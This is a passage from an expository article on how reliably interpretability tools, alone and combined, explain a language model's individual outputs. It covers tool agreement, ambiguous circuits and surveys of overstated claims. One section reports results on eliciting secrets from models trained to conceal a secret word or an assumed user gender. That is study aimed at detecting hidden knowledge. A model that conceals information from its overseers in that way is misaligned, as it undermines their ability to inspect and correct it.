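The result is more convincing because it contradicted what the researchers expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found similar signs in Claude Opus 4.6 with their own method. They changed the rabbit in the tool's description to a mouse and steered the model with the difference, which altered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

One case of a model planning a rhyme shows that models can do this, but not that they always do. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or their tool may have missed the features.

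"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published cases come from those successes. The paper calls these cases existence proofs and a biased sample, and notes that it had no preregistered hypotheses or blinded comparison.

The researchers were satisfied with their explanations for about a quarter of the prompts, but a satisfying explanation may be wrong. Someone explaining a new output could expect to be satisfied about as often on similar prompts, without knowing how often those explanations would be correct. The other case reports give no comparable rate. Eidt and Feldhus walk through one prompt, the Steerling paper shows one passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say how many of their investigations failed.

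A few more successes would add little evidence that the pipeline is reliable. Suppose a team picks five outputs at random and its pipeline explains all five correctly. A pipeline that is wrong 45% of the time would still do this about once in twenty attempts, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. If the team picks the five after seeing the results, the successes put no limit on the error rate, because even a pipeline that is usually wrong will produce five good cases if the team runs it on enough outputs.

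## What agreement between tools can prove

Suppose a side-by-side pipeline explains why a model wrote "Paris". Input attribution gives "France" the highest score, a feature labeled "French geography" is active, and ablating that feature lowers the logit of "Paris". Any one of these results could mislead, but three different tools are unlikely to support the same wrong explanation, so the explanation is probably right.

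Researchers rely on this argument from agreement, sometimes openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats any description of a model component as a hypothesis and reports that many researchers test such hypotheses with a second method. If the second method yields a different description, that counts as refuting the hypothesis. The review also lists convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

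The argument has three premises:

- **Same cause:** the results all bear on one claim about what produced the output.
- **Independent errors:** if the claim is false, a misleading result from one tool doesn't make a misleading result from another more likely.
- **Room to fail:** if the claim is false, each tool would probably have shown something else.

### Whether the results concern the same cause

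Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. Pipelines easily blur the two. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task. To show that a model uses a piece of information, an investigator has to remove or change it and check that later steps change as expected.

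Showing that a part matters is also different from showing what it does. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region itself does.

As with ELIA's features, ablating the "French geography" feature shows that it matters but doesn't test whether its label is correct. It may matter for another reason, such as keeping activations in the range that later layers expect. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

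Their other principles also caution that results depend on how one measures. The choice to explain behaviour by neurons, features or circuits (sets of connected components) is itself a hypothesis, and a good explanation should identify what stays stable when conditions change. Knowing each part's role also doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor region recovered after researchers silenced one side of the brain but not after they silenced both. Someone who had tested only one side might have concluded that it wasn't needed, when either side alone was enough.

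### How much agreement adds

Bayes' rule shows how much the other two premises matter. In terms of odds, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{false})} .$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results if the explanation is true divided by their probability if it is false. When the tools' errors are independent, you can multiply their individual ratios to get the combined ratio.

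Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation has a 50% chance of being true before any tool is run. Each tool gives the expected result 95% of the time when the explanation is true and 70% of the time when it is false.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the explanation is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 50% |
| One tool (95% against 70%) | 1.36 | 58% |
| Three such tools, fully dependent | 1.36 | 58% |
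| Three such tools, independent | 2.50 | 71% |
| One sharper test (90% against 10%) | 9 | 90% |

When three tools are fully dependent, the second and third add no evidence because they always give the same result as the first. Agreement among three independent tools is stronger evidence, but a single test that accepts fewer false explanations provides much more, even though it detects true ones slightly less often. It would take agreement among eight of the weaker independent tools to raise the probability that the explanation is true above 90%.

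Partial dependence between tools can weaken the evidence from their agreement nearly as much as complete dependence. Suppose that, when the explanation is false, there is a 60% chance of a common flaw that makes all three tools show the expected picture. Without the flaw, each tool independently shows it 25% of the time. Each tool still has a false-alarm rate of 70%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. But all three now give a false alarm together about 61% of the time, compared with 34% under independence. If the tools are still independent when the explanation is true, three agreeing results raise its probability to only 59%.

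A contrary result from one of these tools is much stronger evidence than a favourable one. It occurs 5% of the time if the explanation is true and 30% if it is false, so it lowers the probability that the explanation is true from 50% to 14%. If the tools' errors are independent, two favourable results and one contrary result lower it from 50% to 23%. Reporting this as "two of three tools agree" wrongly suggests that the results support the explanation. The calculation assumes that the contrary tool tested the same claim, which an investigator who dislikes its result can always dispute.

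### Errors with a common source

Tools with different names can share many of the same methods and components. Integrated gradients and attribution graphs both use gradients. A feature's label and its ablation depend on the same sparse autoencoder. In ELIA, one language model writes all the explanations.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an unusually clear example of several checks that share a flaw. He asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question he selected 12 neurons by how much the answer suffered when he set them to zero. They did well on every usual check:

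- Zeroing all 12 reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference.
- The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly to the effects of groups.
- The effects carried over to rephrased questions.
- Neurons selected on the original questions also mattered for ten new ones.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions. If the neurons carried information about Paris, a value from the Stockholm question should have harmed the answer, but it changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs to answer any question, rather than stored facts about capitals.

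All the favourable checks relied on zeroing, so they shared its limitations. They showed that the neurons matter, but the four checks together were little better than a single weak check as evidence that the neurons contain knowledge about Paris. Yavuz tested only one small model on a narrow set of questions, but the replacement test takes little work and investigators could add it to many pipelines.

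### Tests that a false explanation would fail

Some common checks easily produce the expected result. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which researchers picked arbitrary directions in a network's activation space and found plausible meanings in the inputs that scored highest on them. In another study they cite, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. A coherent label is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role, because a direction without one might well have received a coherent label too.

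An ablation test is easier to fail, but how easy depends on the comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five language models. For most tasks, the circuits passed the standard test, in which removing the circuit must lower accuracy more than removing the same number of random components of the same types. But with their main method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

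These circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the large groups of neurons that alternate with attention in each layer. Much of the overlap between the circuits was MLP blocks that the models seem to need for almost everything. So a circuit can pass the random comparison even when it has no special connection with its task. Comparing it with other tasks' circuits would expose the problem.

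Circuits of single neurons did better on this test, with a gap of 29.4 points. But the neurons in these circuits changed from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. Someone explaining a single output can therefore use large components, which reveal little about the task, or neurons that may be of little help in explaining the next output.

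*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) cites a 1959 paper in which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that agreement between tests isn't enough. Two methods that measure the same trait should agree more closely than one method does when it measures two different traits. Otherwise, the results may reflect the method more than the trait. Li and Subramani's circuits don't meet this standard, since one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) than two methods' circuits for the same task (0.23).

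### When every link must hold

Agreement can raise confidence only when the tools examine the same claim separately. In a sequence, the final explanation needs every link to be right. Suppose component attribution selects some neurons, a language model labels them, and retrieval finds training texts that match the labels. If each step is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right

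$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or 51% of the time. To make the whole chain right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

Shared errors make a chain more reliable than independent errors would, although they make agreement between parallel tools less informative. The whole chain is right 80% of the time if its three steps always fail together, but only 40% of the time if no two ever do.

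An error in one step rarely stops the process. If a label is wrong, retrieval still returns training texts that match it, so the result looks coherent. The remedy is to test the final claim directly. If the claim passed a test as discriminating as the 90%-against-10% one in the table, confidence in it would rise from 51% to about 90%, without any improvement to the separate steps.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

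Even better tests of the usual kinds may not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data and stated assumptions can determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether interpretability researchers' standards make an explanation identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations instead of guessing at a few.

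Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It can compute "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Or it can compute "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$", then check that either is true. A full explanation has to state which algorithm the network follows and where each step takes place.

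Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran its subnetworks separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results of each of two candidates. They tested each match with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

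One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when only one of them is 1, and 1.5 when both are. If an investigator counts any activation above 0.3 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but with a cut-off of 1 it is an AND gate. The network has no cut-off and passes the number on to the next layer.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the network-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but many remained. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

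Agreement between tools can rule out explanations that predict a different result, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same one. If two rival explanations both predict a result perfectly, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and ten such results still multiply to a ratio of 1. Adding more tools of the same kind therefore doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

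#### The same problem in language models

Méloux and colleagues admit that a three-neuron layer is much simpler than a language model, but later work has found similar ambiguity in trained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for a subnetwork that could do the task without the rest of the model, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two resulting subnetworks each had about 4% of the model's connections and scored 100% on the task. Only 96 of their 2,351 combined connections were in both. Removing either subnetwork reduced accuracy to about 46%.

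Each subnetwork would count as "the" circuit by the usual criteria. However, the search optimises which connections to keep, so it may assemble a working subnetwork that the intact model doesn't rely on in that form. That would weaken the claim that GPT-2 has two mechanisms, but it would hardly justify finding just one of the subnetworks and treating it as the explanation.

In his second study, Yavuz looked at smaller groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are necessary. In three smaller models, he selected 12 neurons for each two-step question and replaced their values with those from the question's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually shifted the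 model's preference to the intermediate answer, as in the Goodfire example, but doing the same with random neurons never did.

He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer, and sometimes one was. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. The model had been less sure of its answer on most of these questions, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. He identified the separate subsets by their effect on the logits, and didn't check whether each one changed the text the model writes.

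The analyst's choices can affect an explanation as much as the model does. *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* reports more than 7,500 defensible variations of an analysis of one model's behaviour on one task. It sorts the resulting claims by which layers they attributed the behaviour to and how many parts were involved. Two variations picked at random led to different claims 73% of the time. Some of these claims differed only in the number of parts, but 48% of the variations pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones, so two random variations would disagree on the layers about 57% of the time.

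#### Different circuits, same computation

Two different circuits can support the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, where a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". Some circuits were extracted using common words and others using rare words. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked different enough to suggest that the models handled rare words in a special way. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

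These tests can detect a real difference, as they did when Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two separate rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. So asking what the model computes, rather than which connections it uses, removes some of the ambiguity, but not all of it, because the rival explanations of the XOR network include different algorithms as well as different locations.

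### What an ambiguous explanation is good for

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the view that if the aim is to predict or control a model, all explanations that do so equally well are acceptable. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the related point that some causal models predict accurately even though the data can't identify the mechanism, while others identify a mechanism but predict nothing.

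The reply is convincing as long as the rival explanations agree about every case the user cares about, but they may agree on the cases someone has tested and disagree on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, with differences such as active or passive wording. A circuit found on one variant often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give further examples, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when a user rephrases the question. They argue that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations that would also pass the test but fail in the new setting.

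Prediction is also an odd standard for an output that has already occurred, because every candidate explanation of the Russian reply "predicts" that the model answered in Russian. The candidates differ in how developers should respond, which is what matters. If the word "vodka" had caused the switch, the developers would have looked for other misleading words in prompts, but if faulty translations in the training data caused it, they should correct the data.

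An investigator only needs to distinguish between explanations that call for different actions. Someone fixing the training data doesn't need to know which of several equivalent circuits produced the Russian words. Joshi and colleagues make this more precise by matching the required evidence to the task. Finding the group of activation directions that a concept occupies may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires telling the individual directions apart.

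### The causal ladder

Many explanations also go beyond what their methods could show, even if every result is correct. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, *association*, concerns what goes together. The next, *intervention*, concerns what happens when someone changes something. The highest, *counterfactuals*, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

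| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can read off refusal from this layer | Whether the layer plays any part in refusing |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
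| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have led to refusal in this case | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Retrieval, feature labels and probes provide evidence of association, while ablation and activation patching provide evidence from intervention. Agreement among tools that only measure association, however strong, doesn't show what an intervention would do. For example, if the model is processing text about France, that alone may explain why a training text resembles the output, a feature's label fits the topic and a probe detects the topic in the activations.

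An explanation of a single output is usually a counterfactual claim that the model would have written something else without a particular word, neuron or training example. Such claims are hard to check in people, because a doctor can't both give a patient a medicine and withhold it. With a language model, an investigator can use activation patching, which reruns the same prompt with one activation changed and everything earlier untouched. This seems to answer some counterfactual questions directly, though Joshi and colleagues list determining when it does so as an open problem, because the investigator has to decide what should stay fixed while the rest of the network reacts. Claims about training data are even harder to check, because testing them requires retraining the model.

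A successful patch also does not rule out alternatives. If copying in one group of activations turns "Rome" into "Paris", that group is enough to change the answer under those conditions. Other groups may be enough too, and the model might have written "Paris" without this group. The results of Chen and colleagues and of Yavuz make both possibilities realistic.

### Two surveys of published claims

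In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues measured how often published claims go beyond what their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models and placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. For example, researchers might ablate some attention heads, which is an intervention, find that accuracy drops, and then call those heads "the circuit" for the task, which suggests that there is no other.

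The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims that could be scored. It was two rungs higher in 12.4%, typically because the method was a probe and the wording was that the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuits had the highest rate of wording above the method's rung, averaging 64%. The abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

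The percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Many researchers write "the circuit" just to mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims that were too strong only because of such conventions, the figure fell to 47.0%. "Encodes" is also ambiguous. The paper's coding rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of association.

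Language models coded the claims under some human supervision. One model made the main set of judgments, and seven models then repeated the classification with fixed instructions. Their estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%, and all seven agreed on which rung the wording belonged on for only about a third of the claims. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found no errors in 84% of them. The study supports the conclusion that overstated wording is common. It doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it that way.

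Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state the assumptions that their causal conclusions need. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway. If it does, the output may change as expected even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that pathway. Work with sparse autoencoders often assumes that the features are the model's own units. As evidence against this, Lin and Liu cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

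Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it settled the causal question, and three others partly did so. The remaining two, both critiques of interpretability methods, kept validation separate from the causal question. Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a score may show that an intervention had an effect without showing that the proposed mechanism caused it.

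Lin and Liu found no sections on assumptions, but they borrowed the expectation of such sections from economics, and interpretability researchers have no such custom. Their finding that eight papers relied on a validation score is more informative, although they chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two coders again found no section on assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where nobody would expect to find one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 abstracts substituted a validation score for an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

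A pipeline's conclusion depends on the assumptions of every tool whose result it uses. If the pipeline also uses agreement between tools as evidence, its conclusion depends on the further assumption that the tools' errors are independent. The tools' individual validation scores cannot test that assumption.

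## Experiments comparing combined tools with single tools

To compare several tools together with one alone, researchers choose cases where they can check the answer, then run each tool by itself and the combination on the same cases. Some experiments test whether the combination finds a flaw in the training data, and others test whether it recovers a fact that the model has learned to hide. Success on either test doesn't show that the combination explains single outputs correctly.

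### Influential words in influential training examples

Input attribution can only highlight words in the prompt. Training data attribution returns whole training examples and leaves the reader to guess what made them influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, joined the two. Their *training-feature attribution* first finds training examples connected to a prediction and then scores the words inside them. If $\psi_j(x)$ is the influence of training example $x^{(j)}$ on the output for $x$, one version of the word scores is

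$$\nabla_{x^{(j)}}\, \psi_j(x),$$

the gradient of the influence with respect to the training example's own text (in practice, the vectors that represent its words). A word scores highly if a small change to it would change how much the example influenced the prediction. Suppose a model labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and one influential training example is "shut up!". If the exclamation mark in "shut up!" gets the highest score, the model may have learned to associate exclamation marks with toxicity.

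Pezeshkpour and colleagues were looking for *artifacts*, patterns that predict the right label in the training data but wouldn't in the real task. One known artifact is the rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews contain. A classifier should infer from the rest of the text whether a review is positive, but the rating reveals the answer. The researchers ran each method on 100 test reviews that contained a rating and counted a success whenever the method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

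| How the method scores words | In the review itself | In similar training examples | In influential training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | 53% | 78% |
| Classifier that separates top-ranked from bottom-ranked examples by their words | | 99% | 48% |
| Every word equally | | | 0% |

The best single tool, integrated gradients, succeeded on 78% of the reviews. The six combinations ranged from 48% to 99% and averaged 77%, so a pairing picked at random could have been expected to do about as well as integrated gradients alone. No component worked well in every pairing. The word classifier gave the best result with similar examples and the worst with influential examples, and integrated gradients did worse with similar examples than alone. The researchers could tell which pairing was best only because they already knew about the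 ratings.

The 0% in the last row probably understates the usefulness of training data attribution a little. It comes from counting all the words in the influential examples equally, and a person reading those examples might well have noticed the ratings.

More importantly, these percentages don't measure how often a method correctly explains an output. When the researchers replaced each rating with its opposite (a 9 became a 1), the model changed its prediction on only 34% of the reviews. Even the most extreme replacement changed only 38%. The rating may have affected the other predictions without deciding them, but a method that lists it for 99% of reviews is finding a flaw in the data more often than the reason for an output. The 99% also came from retrieval, without any estimate of influence.

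A second test used sentence inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that it does merely because the two sentences share words. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the prompt can't reveal that the overlap is what matters. A method succeeded if the top-scoring word in a training example appeared in both of that example's sentences. Influential examples alone achieved 32.0%, and adding either of two gradient methods raised this to 37.9% and 39.5%. With similar examples instead, the same two methods achieved 71.6% and 80.9%. The plain gradient had worked better with influential examples on the film reviews, so which type of example worked better depended on the flaw as well as on the gradient method.

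Pezeshkpour and colleagues followed up their findings with counterfactual tests. In a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the influential examples for a mistake often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". The researchers changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but the model changed only 23% of its answers. This fits the suspicion that the model responds more to the form of the question than to its meaning, although a model that mostly ignored the question and relied on the passage would behave the same way.

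The researchers also ran a small user study in which nine graduate students looked for artifacts inserted into film reviews. In one version, the researchers added extra copies of common adjectives to only the positive training reviews. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try other texts on the model.

| What the students saw | Artifacts found | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
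| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential examples | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The combination did best, but the students who used it also ran more tests on the model, so the highlighted words may have helped mainly by giving them something to test. With nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is also quite uncertain. The biggest practical limitation, which the researchers state, is that the method needs test cases where the flaw causes trouble, and someone who can assemble them may already suspect the flaw.

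### Converting neurons into training examples

Component attribution returns neurons and training data attribution returns texts, so it isn't obvious how to tell whether they agree. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) converted each kind of result into the other.

To go from neurons to texts, they rank training examples by how many important neurons they share with the input. Suppose neurons 12, 40 and 77 matter most for the input. The researchers run the same component attribution on every training example. Each neuron that an example has in common with the input adds

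$$\frac{2^{s}-1}{\log_2(m+1)}$$

to the example's score, where $s$ is the neuron's attribution score for that example and $m$ is its rank there. Say that training example A has neuron 40 in first place with a score of 1, and neuron 12 in third place with a score of 0.5. Its total is $1/1 + 0.41/2 \approx 1.21$. Example B shares only neuron 77, in second place with a score of 0.8, so its total is $0.74/1.58 \approx 0.47$. A therefore ranks above B.

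To go from texts to neurons, the method takes the training examples with the most influence on the model's output for the input and lists the most important neuron for each one. For example, if the top example is C, whose most important neuron is 8, and the second is A, whose most important neuron is 40, the list begins with neurons 8 and 40.

Converting between important neurons and influential training examples is inexact in both directions. Ranking examples by shared neurons is a kind of retrieval, so it measures only resemblance. A neuron that matters for an influential training example may not matter for the input.

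Yu and colleagues compared training examples found by two methods of training data attribution with examples found through neurons, using three language models with 125 to 560 million parameters. The two attribution methods agreed on more than 80% of the most influential examples. In the top tenth, the examples found through neurons overlapped with either method's list by less than 20%. Two tenths picked at random would share about 10%, so the overlap was at most twice that expected by chance.

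They interpret the low overlap as a sign that the tools provide complementary information, and they recommend combining them. That may be true, but the overlap would be just as low if one of the tools were wrong, and there is some reason to suspect the influence scores. With one model, the ten most influential examples for every input in the sentence-inference test came from the same 30 of the 10,000 training examples, while the neuron-based ranking drew on 1,776. A method that returns nearly the same examples for every input reveals little about why the model produced a particular output.

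The researchers next tested the neurons by keeping only the top-ranked one active and setting the others to zero. On a fact-checking dataset, the smallest model still gave its original answer 88% of the time, compared with 87% when the active neuron was chosen at random. The result is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked neuron matters. Almost any neuron would have passed the test, because the attention heads were still working and could apparently produce most answers without these neurons.

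Switching off the 100 top-ranked neurons was a better test. Without the top 100 from component attribution, the same model kept its answer in 67.8% of cases, compared with 99.9% without 100 random neurons, so component attribution had found neurons that affected the answer. Switching off the neurons obtained by converting influential training examples had much less effect, and the model kept its answer in 98.6% of cases. In another of the three models, switching off any of these groups of neurons hardly changed the answers.

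Finally, Yu and colleagues trained models on only the examples that each method ranked as most influential. Models trained on randomly chosen examples were more accurate, probably because the influential examples resembled one another and more varied sets generally produced better models. This result is a good argument against choosing training data by influence score, but it is weaker evidence about explanations, because an influence score estimates the effect of one example when the rest of the training data stays in place. Ten near-copies of a useful example could each have a high score but together make a poor training set.

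### Retrieval with linear operations

Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles need a lot of training before they can interpret anything. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether they reveal more than one could learn by searching stored activations. Their system, HARP, gives an AI agent a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the text around it. The agent also gets a few operations from linear algebra. To find the themes in an activation $a$, it works in a loop:

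1. It searches for the stored activations closest to $a$ and reads the texts that produced them.
2. It guesses a common theme and averages the activations that fit, which gives a direction $u$ of length 1.
3. It removes the part of $a$ that lies along this direction, leaving $a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$.
4. It searches again with $a'$. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the theme and looks for another.

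Suppose an activation has 4 units in a "music" direction and 3 in a perpendicular "law" direction. The first search will mostly return texts about music. Removing the music direction turns (4, 3) into (0, 3), so the next search returns texts about law.

The researchers compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle on Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. In the first two rows of the table, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last two rows cover models that other researchers had trained to conceal either a secret word or an assumption about the user's gender.

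| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, with only closely related texts as negatives | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP outperformed both rivals at eliciting gender, but the activation oracle was better at eliciting the secret words. The abstract nevertheless states that HARP outperforms both rivals on eliciting secrets.

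These results are limited evidence about combining tools, because HARP used only one half of its system for concept detection and the other half for secret words. For concept detection, the agent wrote 25 sentences, some containing the concept and some not, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations. This is a simple linear probe that needs no database, and it beat the trained tools. For the secret words, the agent ran a single search and identified the dominant theme, without removing any directions, and came close to the oracle's performance.

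Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the full loop on a task in which each method listed five main concepts in a document's average activation. As judged by a language model, HARP's lists covered 1.9 times as much as the sparse autoencoder's and 1.6 times as much as the oracle's. Removing each theme before searching for the next probably helped, since the oracle's answers were often repetitive. But the documents included summaries of congressional bills, and the original database had too few legal texts to handle them. Balasubramanian and Feizi added more and got good results. Retrieval has the real advantage that this required no retraining, but it also meant that HARP was run a second time with better data and the other methods weren't. HARP also makes several calls to a language model for each activation, so some of its lead may come from using more computation.

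All four tasks in the table test only what information an activation contains. A steering experiment changes the activations, so it comes closer to testing whether the model uses that information. Adding HARP's directions produced text more relevant to the intended concept than adding the sparse autoencoder's did (0.78 against 0.42). On a score that also required the text to be fluent and follow the instructions, HARP got 0.20 and the sparse autoencoder got 0.02.

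### From internal units to training data

A pipeline that finds an important attention head can go on to ask which training texts produced it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this by restricting the influence formula to the head's own weights:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{probe}} .$$

Here $z$ is a training text, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on it, $\theta_h$ is the weights of the head, and $H_{\theta_h}$ is an approximate Hessian for those weights. The formula ends with $f_{\text{probe}}$, a measure of how well the head does its job, where the usual formula has the loss on a test input. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A positive score means that giving the text more weight should strengthen the head.

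They mainly studied *induction heads*, which help a model continue a pattern by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". In four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the researchers scored the texts from the stretch of training in which these heads form, then repeated that stretch with altered data. Removing the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Doing either with the same number of random texts had almost no effect.

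This retraining step, which was missing from the investigation of Claude's Russian replies, gives good causal evidence that the influential texts changed when the heads formed. It would be wrong to conclude that the heads exist because of those texts. The heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed the influential texts or duplicated them, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts in the relevant stretch.

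The top-ranked texts were very repetitive. Many came from LaTeX and XML files, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense for a head that continues patterns, but someone who knew what the head does could have searched for repetitive text directly. Since the main comparison was with random texts, it's unclear how much the influence calculation adds to such a search. Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model extract patterns from the top texts and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. The largest model gained more from patterns found with the smallest model (9.8%) than from patterns found with the largest model itself (2.6%).

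They calculated the scores for two larger models, with one and seven billion parameters, but didn't retrain those models. The method also counts only a text's direct effect on the head, so a text that mainly strengthened an earlier head that the induction head depends on could get a low score despite being important.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extend the idea to behaviours that nobody has traced to a particular head. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, refuses a request. Their pipeline has three steps:

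1. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's activation on each prompt, and the researchers keep 75 features that differ between harmful and harmless requests.
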